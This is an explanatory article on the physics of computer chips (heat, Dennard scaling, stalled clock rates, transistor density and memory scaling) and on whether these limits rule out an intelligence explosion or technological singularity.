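# Physical limits of computer chips and whether they cap machine intelligence

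## What is the claim that chip limits cap machine intelligence?

A modern computer chip is a small piece of silicon covered with billions of electronic switches. Physics limits what these switches can do, since each one takes up space and gives off heat when it works. From the 1970s until the mid-2000s, engineers made the switches both smaller and faster, so processors sped up with every generation. Then the speed of individual processors largely stopped rising because chips could not get rid of the heat. Some writers take this as a sign that machine intelligence has a ceiling, or at least that a "technological singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, will not happen. Others reply that computing has hit barriers before and got past them by changing its underlying technology.

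### Transistors, clock cycles and heat

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current flows between the other two. A handful of transistors wired together can compute a simple logical function, such as outputting 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Several thousand can multiply two numbers.

These steps have to happen in order, so a processor contains a clock, a circuit that sends out a regular pulse. After each pulse, the signals on the chip need time to settle at their new values before the next pulse comes. The time between two pulses is one clock cycle, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second. The original IBM PC of 1981 ran at 4.77 megahertz (million cycles per second). In 2002 Intel introduced a Pentium 4 that ran at 3 gigahertz (billion cycles per second), more than 600 times as fast. The fastest production processor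 of 2024 peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, about twice the 2002 rate.

Heat comes from the switching itself. A transistor's gate and the wire attached to it hold a little electric charge. To switch the transistor, the circuit pushes charge onto the gate, and to switch it back it drains the charge off again. Both times the charge passes through some resistance, which turns electrical energy into heat. One full round costs an energy of CV², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate and wire hold per volt) and V is the voltage. For a whole chip the heat per second is

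P = a × N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors, a the fraction of them that switch in a typical cycle, and f the clock rate. Some round numbers give a feel for it. With a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and a voltage of one volt, each round costs 10⁻¹⁵ joules. A billion transistors all switching three billion times a second would then give off 3,000 watts, as much as a powerful electric kettle, from an area not much bigger than a thumbnail. Real chips survive because only a few percent of the transistors switch in any one cycle; at 3% the figure is 90 watts. But if the clock rate doubles and nothing else changes, so does the heat. For decades designers offset this by shrinking C and V with each generation, a pattern known as Dennard scaling, which failed around 2005.

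Clock rate is also a poor measure of how much work a chip gets through. For AI the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the usual measure of speed is FLOP per second (FLOP/s). That speed is a product of four things:

FLOP/s = chips × cores per chip × operations per core per cycle × clock rate

In September 2006 Intel showed a research prototype chip with 80 simple cores, which are processing units that can each run their own stream of instructions. The chip measured 300 square millimetres and reached a trillion FLOP/s. Intel said the cores ran at 3.1 gigahertz, which works out at about four operations per core per cycle. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive, contrasted the chip with the first supercomputer to reach a trillion FLOP/s, eleven years earlier, which had needed nearly 10,000 Pentium Pro processors. Most of the gain per chip came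 from doing more operations at once.

### What Moore's law counts

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, the form now in general use. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of 32 per decade.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not its clock rate, FLOP/s or heat output. People confuse these because smaller transistors were also faster until about 2005, so the measures moved together. Science Questions with Surprising Answers (2013), a West Texas A&M University site, mixes them in its argument against the singularity. It starts from "exponential growth in computer chip power" but then correctly defines the law by the number of transistors in a processor, which had doubled every two years for forty years. Clock rates had been nearly flat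 for the last eight of those years, while the transistor count kept doubling.

Moore's law describes what an industry managed to do at a price customers would pay, and is not a law of nature. It could end because of cost well before physical limits prevent another doubling. *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a sceptical work on AI, raises this concern because the point of Moore's observation was falling cost, and the technologies for handling microscopic transistors are inherently expensive.

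### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The singularity is a broader and vaguer label for what would follow. In *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Glenn Zorpette described smart machines creating smarter ones, with each generation taking days or weeks instead of years or decades.

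The word "singularity" has a strict sense and a loose one, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity if it grows without bound in finite time. For example, 1/(T − t) passes every limit as the time t approaches the date T. Exponential growth never does this, however steep it gets. In the loose sense, a singularity is technological change too fast for people to follow. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point, so he can only have meant the loose sense. Any finite ceiling on hardware rules out the strict kind, at least if intelligence depends on hardware, but ruling out the loose kind takes much more than that.

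### Who made the clock-rate argument

People usually summarise the sceptical case as the claim that innovation has stopped accelerating and begun to slow. The evidence they give is that clock rates have stalled because chips cannot shed heat quickly enough, even while transistor counts keep growing. They credit this argument to Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, and Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons laboratory. Both argued that innovation is slowing, but the two articles people cite for the argument contain nothing about clock rates or chip heat.

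Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, worked on a far grander scale. Modis gathered thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, from the big bang to the Internet, 302 dates in all, and merged them into 28 milestones. The method assumes that the milestones are about equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added by milestone i is then

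ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where I is the common importance and ΔTᵢ the gap to the next milestone. Shorter gaps mean bigger jumps. Modis fitted two curves to the jumps: an exponential, and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve (growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off). The S-curve version fitted better, at a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and put the fastest change in history around 1990. The transistor appears once, sharing a milestone with DNA and nuclear energy.

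That is a thin margin, and four years later Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, admitted that "there are too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". The forecasts have had a mixed record since. In 2020 Modis published an update under the same title, noting that the exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and none had come, whereas the S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years too early for the S-curve and fifteen too late for the exponential. Modis still expects a slowdown, with AI at the crest and a lesser cluster of inventions around 2050. However, refitting the curve to a shorter list of human milestones has moved the peak from about 1990 to somewhere between the Internet and AI, and an estimate that keeps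 moving toward the present is weak evidence that the peak has passed.

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 important events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. The fitted rate peaks in 1873. US patents per head of US population peak in 1916. From the curve, Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its limit by 2004. This was explicitly an economic limit, which Huebner expected technology to reach before any physical one. For example, a canal across the continental United States is physically possible, but nobody will pay for it. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, treated the claim as being about innovators becoming a smaller share of the world's population, which also has nothing to do with chips.

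Huebner's measure, innovations per person, suits this subject especially poorly. The twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but the rate fell because population grew faster than the number of innovations. Dividing by population only makes sense as long as people do the inventing. Huebner partly recognized this, and listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

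The clock rates appear to originate in a CNET report on the same September 2006 Intel event, summarised in Neowin's *Intel pledges 80 cores in five years*. The event does show that heat had become the binding constraint. According to Computerworld's *Intel boasts three Ts*, Intel's technology chief, Justin Rattner, put the 80-core prototype's heat output at 200 watts and called that "clearly too much". But the event is a strange choice of evidence that innovation was slowing. Clock rate, one of the four factors in the FLOP/s product, had stalled, but Intel was demonstrating progress on another, core count.

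Modis later made an argument about chips based on transistor counts. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, noted that the doubling time in Moore's law had lengthened since 1965 and that Moore himself expected only three more generations. Three doublings would multiply the count by eight at most, and Modis drew an S-curve that levels off by the late 2020s. Modis assumed this ceiling and constrained the curve to reach it by then. The ceiling also looks too low. The newest Intel processor in the 2012 chart, Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so a factor of eight gives roughly 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion.

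### Hawkins's argument and the reply

Around the time of the IEEE Spectrum report, Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, made a better argument, which doesn't depend on chip progress slowing today. He argued that even if machines could improve themselves, it would not matter much, because "in the end there are limits to how big and fast computers can run". In his view, self-improvement would only lead to the same place a bit sooner.

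If intelligence depends on hardware, chip limits rule out a strict singularity, in which machine intelligence grows without bound. Whether they rule out a looser kind depends on how far machines can improve before reaching those limits. If machines made a century's worth of human engineering progress in five years, most people would call that a singularity, even if progress had a ceiling. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) accepts that physical limits exist and that no future hardware will overcome them, but argues that they may be so far off that nobody would notice them during an intelligence explosion.

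The more famous reply is from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that a new hardware paradigm (a basic technology for building computers) takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. A speaker in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) described this as a "cascade of S-curves", in which each technology levels off while the overall trend continues upward. Modis answers that the cascade itself sits inside a larger S-curve, which will also level off. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements over the history of technological change, and much less about the machines. That describes the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis rather well, but the chip question is narrower, and parts of it have numerical answers.

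### The argument in three premises

Put as strongly as its defenders could want, the limits argument has three premises:

1. Machine intelligence can keep growing only if hardware performance keeps growing.
2. The growth of hardware performance has a ceiling.
3. That ceiling lies too low for a singularity.

The stalled clock rate bears only on the second, and only on one factor in it.

One test of premise 1 is whether AI systems still get better when the hardware is held fixed. If new algorithms reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, intelligence can keep rising for a while after chips stop improving. Yampolskiy leans this way, arguing that better hardware mostly makes a system faster, while getting better at self-improvement takes new algorithms. It also matters whether more chips can substitute for better ones, because a limit on each chip doesn't by itself limit total computing power.

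Premise 2 is almost certainly true if it means the ultimate limits set by physics, but much less certain if it means any nearer limit. A flattening in FLOP per joule, the amount of computation a chip does per unit of energy, would be evidence that silicon is close to its limit, since heat is what stopped clock speeds from rising. A replacement for silicon that works outside the laboratory would be evidence against a near ceiling.

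The argument depends most on premise 3, which gets the least attention. Defending it takes two numbers, the performance that the ceiling allows and the performance that a singularity requires, and sceptics have usually supplied only the first. In 2006 Modis estimated that supercomputers would top out below 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and offered this as a refutation of Kurzweil, who had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond. But 10²⁵ is several million times the speed of the fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s, and Modis did not estimate how much computing power an intelligent machine would need.

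## Why did clock rates stop rising?

Clock rates stopped rising because, by about 2004, engineers had lowered the voltage nearly as far as they could. The limit comes from how electrons behave at room temperature, which better manufacturing cannot change.

### The power equation

Each cycle of charging and discharging a wire uses energy CV², whatever the wire's resistance. Raising the wire and the gates it drives, with combined capacitance C, to the supply voltage V takes a charge of CV. The power supply delivers all of that charge at voltage V, so it provides energy CV². Only half of this is stored, because the wire's voltage averages V/2 as it climbs from zero to V. The other half turns into heat in the transistor that connects the wire to the supply. When the circuit switches back, the stored half turns into heat too. A wire made of a better conductor would charge faster but turn the same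 amount of energy into heat.

For a whole chip, the equation for heat per second shortens to

P = αCV²f

where C now takes in all the gates and wires together, and α, the activity factor, is the fraction of that capacitance that the chip charges up in an average cycle. (Engineers who count charging and discharging as separate events put a ½ in front.) Voltage matters most because it enters as a square. Cutting it by 30% halves the power, while cutting any of the others by 30% saves only 30%.

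### Dennard scaling

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to a transistor when its dimensions and voltages shrink together. They started from a typical commercial transistor with a channel 5 micrometres long and divided its voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by five. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stayed the same, and electrons crossed a shorter channel at an unchanged speed. The team built both sizes, and the measured curves matched once rescaled by five.

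The industry moved in smaller steps, shrinking lengths by a factor of about 1.4 per generation. This halves each transistor's area (1.4² ≈ 2), so twice as many fit on a chip. Gate capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of 2/1.4 ≈ 1.4. Voltage and current each fall by the same factor. The time a transistor needs to switch the next one is the charge it must move divided by the current, CV/I. That also falls by a factor of 1.4, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor, CV²f, is multiplied by (1/1.4) × (1/2) × 1.4 = 1/2. A chip with twice as many transistors, each giving off half the heat, is therefore no hotter than before. Dennard and colleagues concluded that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged" however many circuits a chip holds.

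The sum comes out very differently if the voltage stays put:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | same | same |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
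| Power density | same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame label constant-voltage scaling "Today". Ten generations of it would multiply power density by a thousand. A chip that gave off 100 watts per square centimetre in 2004 would now give off 100 kilowatts per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as the surface of the Sun. Holding the clock rate constant removes most but not all of that growth, so designers also have to leave parts of the chip idle, a practice known as dark silicon.

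Transistor counts have grown several hundredfold since Dennard scaling failed, but designers lost the ability to run all the new transistors at once, at ever higher speed. Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls Dennard scaling a precondition for Moore's law, which seems too strong given that growth.

The industry had not followed the 1974 scaling rules exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and only then began to fall in step with transistor size. Clock rates doubled each generation instead of rising by the 1.4 times those rules predicted, and power density rose thirtyfold. The extra speed came mostly from design, especially from cutting each instruction into more and shorter steps so that less had to happen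 in each clock cycle. This approach has a limit, because every step needs at least a few transistors in a row. Even if voltage had kept falling, clock growth would probably have dropped back to 1.4 times per generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off works like a hill between its two ends, and the gate voltage sets the height of the hill. Electrons at room temperature have a range of thermal energies, and the number with enough energy to get over the hill falls exponentially with its height. The current that gets across is proportional to

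e^(qV/kT)

where q is the charge of an electron, V the gate voltage, k Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy) and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about 27 °C, kT/q is 25.9 millivolts. Changing the current tenfold takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 times that, or about 60 millivolts. No transistor that works by raising and lowering such a hill can do better at room temperature, whatever its size. Real ones do somewhat worse: figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply about 80.

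The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor counts as switched on. If it is 300 millivolts, lowering the gate to zero cuts the current to 1/100,000 of its value at the threshold. Dennard scaling requires dividing the threshold by 1.4 each generation. The first reduction, to 214 millivolts, makes the switched-off transistor leak about 27 times as much. After one more generation, each transistor leaks 280 times as much as the original, and there are four times as many transistors.

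Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that leakage was the one part of their transistor's behaviour that did not scale down, and that scaling it would mean dividing the temperature by the same factor as the lengths. Leakage hardly mattered then, because a typical threshold was 2 volts, which left room for the current to fall by more than thirty factors of ten when the transistor was switched off. Three decades later, thresholds were much lower and leakage mattered a great deal. For a circuit of the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market in 2004, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the best threshold was already down to about 180 or 190 millivolts.

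Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes transistors slower. The current through a switched-on transistor depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, roughly as the square of the difference in the 1974 design. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 cuts the current to a third and makes the transistor switch about half as fast.

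Designers therefore have to trade heat from switching against heat from leakage. Lowering the threshold voltage increases leakage but allows a lower supply voltage, which reduces switching energy. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that the best balance is where leakage is about 30% of switching power, and pointed out that designers deliberately chose high leakage for their fastest chips. Beyond that point, lowering the two voltages further increases leakage power by more than it reduces switching power.

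Chips of that time also leaked current through the gate insulator, which had thinned along with everything else. It was down to five or six layers of atoms, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, a summary of a 2004 New York Times report. Electrons can tunnel through a layer that thin. A different insulating material fixed this leak by doing the same electrical job at a greater thickness, but the 60-millivolt limit has no such fix.

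### The cube law

A higher voltage pushes more current through each transistor, which charges the next gate sooner. In a processor's working range, the clock rate f that a chip can sustain rises very roughly in proportion to its voltage V. To run the same chip faster, engineers have to raise both, so its power, which scales with V²f, grows roughly as the cube of the clock rate. Doubling the clock rate therefore takes about eight times the power. Near the top of the chip's range, each increase in voltage adds less speed, so power rises even more steeply with clock rate.

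The cube law also means that lowering the clock rate saves power. Two circuits at half the clock rate do as much work as one at full speed, and if their voltage can also be halved, they use a quarter of the power. The transistors' threshold voltage rarely allows so large a drop, but even with a smaller one the saving is large. This is the main reason the industry turned to many cores.

### Intel's turn in 2004

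In 2002 Intel was still planning for much faster clocks. The Pentium 4's clock rate had doubled from 1.5 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.06 in November 2002, and according to a 2005 article on the hardware site AnandTech, Intel told developers that the design could reach "the 10 GHz space". Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that early industry consensus forecasts put processors at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but processors of that generation ran at 3 to 4.

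In February 2004, Intel launched Prescott, a new version of the Pentium 4 with 90-nanometre transistors. AnandTech reported that Intel had hoped it would reach 5 gigahertz. After many revisions it reached 3.8 and gave off up to 115 watts, of which leakage made up somewhere between 35% and 50%. Prescott also split instructions into more than 30 steps, which took extra circuitry and power.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4, and brought its dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," said Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. Under the cube law, by which power rises with the cube of the clock rate, a chip that uses 115 watts at 3.8 gigahertz would use 150 watts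 at about 4.15 gigahertz and about 2,100 watts at 10 gigahertz.

In October 2004, Intel dropped a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that it had already postponed once. The Register predicted in *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) that Intel would probably cross the 4-gigahertz mark in 2006, but it did not.

### Clock rates in 2026

| Year | Processor | Top clock rate (GHz) |
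|---|---|---|
| 1981 | IBM PC | 0.00477 |
| 2000 | AMD Athlon | 1.0 |
| 2002 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.06 |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 (Prescott) | 3.8 |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 |
| 2026 | Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 5.7 |

From 1981 to 2002 the top clock rate grew by about 36% a year. From 2004 to 2024 it grew by about 2.5% a year, and even that overstates the growth in sustained speed, because recent chips hold their top rate only for short periods when conditions allow. TweakTown's *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus CPU Review* (2026) lists the 285K, a current Intel desktop chip, with a base rate of 3.7 gigahertz, slightly below the Pentium 4 of 2004, and a maximum power of 250 watts. Chips have therefore passed Otellini's 150-watt line, but the added power has brought little extra speed.

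AMD's clock rates show a similar pattern. Its desktop chips have peaked at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, which also reports a rumour that the next generation could exceed 6 gigahertz. In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* that AMD's newest server processors pass 5 gigahertz and have up to 256 cores.

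AI accelerators, the chips that train and run today's AI systems, have even lower clock rates. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 peaks at about 2 gigahertz and AMD's MI355X of 2025 at 2.4, both below the Pentium 4 of 2002. Designers chose these lower rates because an accelerator's work splits easily into parallel pieces, so the cube law favours many arithmetic units at a modest clock rate.

### Signals and distance

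The speed of light is a barrier to higher clock rates, as heat is. Light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle at 3 gigahertz, 3 centimetres at 10 gigahertz, which is about the width of a large chip, and 3 millimetres at 100 gigahertz.

Signals on a chip travel much slower than light because each wire has to be charged through its own resistance. The delay is proportional to resistance times capacitance, and both grow with length, so doubling a wire's length quadruples its delay. Reasonable round figures for a thin wire are 1,000 ohms and 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, which give a delay of about 80 picoseconds over one millimetre. Over ten millimetres the delay is 8,000 picoseconds, or 24 cycles at 3 gigahertz, whereas light would cover the same distance in 33 picoseconds.

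If a wire gets 1.4 times shorter, narrower and thinner, its resistance rises by a factor of 1.4 and its capacitance falls by the same factor, so its delay stays the same while the transistors around it speed up. Dennard and colleagues also pointed this out. The delay of a wire that crosses the whole chip doubles every generation, because the wire gets narrower and thinner without getting shorter, which doubles its resistance.

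Engineers responded by replacing aluminium wires with copper, improving the insulation and adding more layers of wiring. They also cut long wires into short segments, with a small amplifier called a repeater between them. In the example above, a repeater every millimetre reduces the 24 cycles to about three. But repeaters take space and power. Markov estimated in 2014 that they made up 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips, and that a single cycle was far too short for a signal to cross the chip.

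This barrier is less strict than the heat barrier, because a signal can take several cycles to arrive if the design allows for it. Small circuits can also run faster than the chip around them. The adders in the 3.8-gigahertz Prescott, for example, ran at 7.6 gigahertz. But the more cycles a chip spends waiting for data from elsewhere, the less a faster clock helps. No change of materials can make signals travel faster than light. A computer with a clock a thousand times faster than today's would have to fit the parts that work closely together into a fraction of a millimetre, or let them wait. That limits how fast a machine can run a chain of dependent steps, though not how many separate chains it can work on at once.

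### Could better cooling bring clock growth back?

Overclockers run processors far above their rated speed for sport. For record attempts they cool the chip with liquefied gas, so the records show how fast a processor can run when removing heat is hardly a constraint. An AMD FX-8370 held the record from 2014 to 2022 at 8,723 MHz, according to Hofer's *9206 MHz* (2026). In March 2024 a team that included Plaisier (2024) reached 9,118 MHz with an Intel chip cooled by liquid helium, and some people thought nobody would ever beat it. The Chinese overclocker wytiwx reached 9,206 MHz in May 2026, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*.

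That is a gain of 5.5% in twelve years. The record is also only about 50% faster than a 6.2-gigahertz desktop processor that Intel sold in 2024. One core reached the record speed briefly while the others ran slower or not at all, and record hunters pick their chip from dozens or hundreds of candidates. During an earlier 9-gigahertz run, the chip was reportedly at −250 °C (HWCooling, *Breakthrough overclocking record*).

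Under the cube law, heat rises with the cube of the clock rate, so cooling that removes ten times as much heat allows a clock only about 2.2 times as fast. To raise clock rates by 36% a year again, engineers would have to remove two and a half times as much heat each year as the year before.

A chip designed for the cold might run at lower voltages than the record-setting overclocked chips, whose thresholds were designed for ordinary temperatures. Its threshold could be much lower because the 60 millivolts shrink in proportion to absolute temperature. Dennard and colleagues mentioned this approach in 1974, but warned that electrons also move more easily in cold silicon, which upsets the rest of the scaling. Even without that problem, dividing the temperature by 1.4 per generation would take it from 300 kelvin to 78, about where nitrogen turns liquid, in only four generations, or roughly eight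 years of the old progress. Pumping heat from there back up to room temperature takes at least 2.9 joules of work for every joule removed, and real refrigerators need several times that, which would cancel much of the energy saved.

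## How densely can circuits be packed?

Clock rates leveled off when voltages stopped falling, but engineers kept shrinking transistors at nearly the old pace for another decade. Shrinking has its own obstacles, though, and each new manufacturing process now adds much less density than earlier ones did.

### What "2 nanometres" refers to

Chipmakers name each manufacturing process after a length, which up to the 1990s was roughly the length of a transistor's gate. After that, the length in the name kept shrinking by about 30% per generation, whether or not the transistors did. When IBM (2026) announced a "0.7 nanometre" technology, it acknowledged that such names now refer to a generation of manufacturing, not an exact dimension.

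Two more informative measures are the gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the distance from one wire to the next in the most crowded layer. WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives both for N3E, the main "3-nanometre" process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gives them for Intel's newest process. Jones (2025) complained in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's technical paper on N2, which has been in volume production since 2025, contained no pitches.

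| Process | Nominal size | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Area of one memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3E | 3 nm | 48 nm | 23 nm | 0.021 µm² |
| Intel 18A | 1.8 nm | 50 nm | 32 nm | 0.021 µm² |
| TSMC N2 | 2 nm | unpublished | unpublished | 0.0175 µm² |

Samsung's SF2 also competes in this class. TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (July 2026) put its yield, the share of chips that work, at 50 to 60%.

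Gate pitch and cell height determine density. Designers build logic from small ready-made circuits, called cells, which sit in rows of equal height. On N3E, the gate pitch is 48 nanometres and the smallest cells are 143 nanometres tall, so each gate position takes up 48 × 143 ≈ 6,900 square nanometres, and a square millimetre fits 146 million of them. Each position can hold two transistors, one n-type and one p-type, for a maximum of 291 million. Gaps between cells reduce this to WikiChip's figure of 216 million, or about 4,600 square nanometres per transistor, the area of a square 68 nanometres on a side.

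Estimates of N2's density vary. TSMC claims that N2P, a variant with the same design rules, has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E, which would be about 260 million transistors per square millimetre. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* quotes a TechInsights figure of about 313 million for the 2-nanometre class. That figure is probably for N2, which Jones ranks as the densest. Jones, writing for TechInsights, took the firm's own measurements of N3E and applied TSMC's announced gain of 1.15. Dividing 313 million by 1.15 gives 272 million for N3E, a quarter more than WikiChip's number for the same process. Analysts evidently assume different cells, so ratios between generations are more reliable than absolute densities.

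### Short channels and surrounding gates

The gate does not have sole control over the hill that holds electrons back in a switched-off transistor. The far end of the channel, the drain, sits at the supply voltage and pulls the hill down. In a long channel the drain's influence dies out before it reaches the top. In a short one it doesn't, and the transistor leaks. With a gate above and below a thin channel, the influence fades over a distance of about

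λ = √(1.5 × t × d)

where t is the thickness of the silicon, d the effective thickness of the insulator, and 1.5 comes from the electrical properties of the two materials. A common rule of thumb is that the gate should be at least five or six times as long as λ.

*Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets* (Asanovski et al., 2026) describes transistors that the Belgian research institute imec built at a 48-nanometre gate pitch, the same as N3E's. The channel is a sheet of silicon 17 nanometres wide and 6.5 nanometres thick, with an insulator equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. That gives a λ of about 3.1 nanometres, so by the rule the gate should be 16 to 19 nanometres long, and the actual length is 19 nanometres.

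So to shorten the gate, engineers have to thin the channel or wrap the gate around more of it. In older transistors, the gate lay flat on top of the channel. In 2011, Intel introduced the fin, an upright channel with the gate on three sides. In the current design, gate-all-around, the gate completely surrounds a stack of horizontal sheets. Products made with N2, 18A and SF2 already use it. Gate-all-around also helps with the voltage problem. Intel (2026) found that at 0.5 volts, processor cores with surrounding gates and power wiring on the back of the chip ran about 30% faster than cores built with fins.

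Silicon sheets cannot get much thinner because, according to Lammers, electrons scatter off the surfaces of sheets below about 3 nanometres, which reduces the current. At that thickness the scaling length λ is 2.1 nanometres, so the shortest silicon gate that works well is perhaps 11 to 13 nanometres long.

Quantum tunnelling sets a harder limit at smaller sizes. An electron has a small chance of passing straight through the hill, and that chance falls exponentially with the hill's width. For a hill 0.3 electronvolts high and typical properties of silicon, each nanometre removed from the width raises the chance by a factor of about 11. Tunnelling is negligible at 19 nanometres, but at about 5 nanometres it leaks as much current as the heat-driven route over the top. Unlike the leakage that stopped voltages from falling, this kind would persist in a cold chip. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk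 cited an estimate of 4 to 5 nanometres for the minimum gate length and expected the industry to reach it by 2030. With gates still near 19 nanometres in 2026, it almost certainly won't.

### No two transistors alike

The imec channel contains about 100,000 silicon atoms and is about 48 atomic layers thick. Manufacturers used to set a transistor's threshold voltage by scattering impurity atoms through the channel. At a concentration of 10¹⁸ per cubic centimetre, a common value in older designs, a channel this small would hold two impurity atoms on average, but one transistor in eight would have none and one in sixteen would have five or more. To avoid this random variation, manufacturers now leave the channel nearly pure and set the threshold mainly through the choice of gate materials.

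Stray charges are harder to avoid. An electron stuck in the gate insulator shifts the threshold voltage by its charge divided by the gate's capacitance. For the imec device this comes to about 5 millivolts, enough to change the leakage current by a fifth. The shift would be about a thousand times smaller in the flat transistors, one micrometre on each side, that Asanovski and colleagues used for comparison.

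A chip has to work even with its worst transistors. If threshold voltages follow a bell curve, about a hundred transistors out of 50 billion will be more than six standard deviations from the average. Designers allow for them by raising the supply voltage, which increases power use.

### Memory cells

Variation does the most damage in static memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and each inverter holds the other in its state. If the two are poorly matched, the bit can flip when the processor reads it, so designers can't shrink SRAM cells as freely as logic.

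TSMC's SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres on its "7-nanometre" process of 2018 and 0.021 on its "5-nanometre" process of 2020. It did not shrink on N3E, which WikiChip called "a catastrophe for chip designers". Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a cell of 0.0175 square micrometres on N2. Density therefore rose 1.5 times in seven years, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it 11 times.

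Chips mix logic with memory, so the stall in memory scaling limits how much a whole chip can shrink. TSMC calculates chip density assuming a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. N3E packed logic about 1.56 times as densely as the process before it but left SRAM and analog density essentially unchanged. A chip with that mix therefore shrank to 0.5/1.56 + 0.5 = 82% of its old area, which raised its overall density only 1.2 times.

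A gigabyte of SRAM on N2 would cover about 210 square millimetres, at TSMC's figure of 38 million bits per square millimetre. AI chips therefore keep most of their data on separate memory chips.

### Wires, and power from the back

A thin wire has more resistance than its small cross-section alone would cause. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, but at a 23-nanometre pitch a wire is only about 12 nanometres wide, so they often hit its walls. Copper also needs a lining to keep it from seeping into the insulation, and the lining conducts badly. A lining 2 nanometres thick on each side would take up a third of the wire's width. WikiChip reports that a new lining reduced signal delay on N3E's wires by about 20%, but linings can't be thinned indefinitely.

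Until recently, power and signals shared the wiring above the transistors. Power lines have to be thick to limit the voltage lost to resistance, so they took up space that signals needed. Intel's 18A process moves the power lines to the back of the wafer and connects them to the transistors from below. According to Intel, this made the worst momentary voltage drops about ten times smaller and shrank blocks of logic by 6 to 11%.

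This arrangement also explains why Intel's 18A process is 1.3 times as dense as its predecessor, Intel 3, even though both have a 50-nanometre gate pitch and 18A has a coarser metal pitch, 32 nanometres against 30. Much of the recent progress in density has come from rearranging the parts in this way. That can't be repeated indefinitely, because the power lines can only be moved out of the way once.

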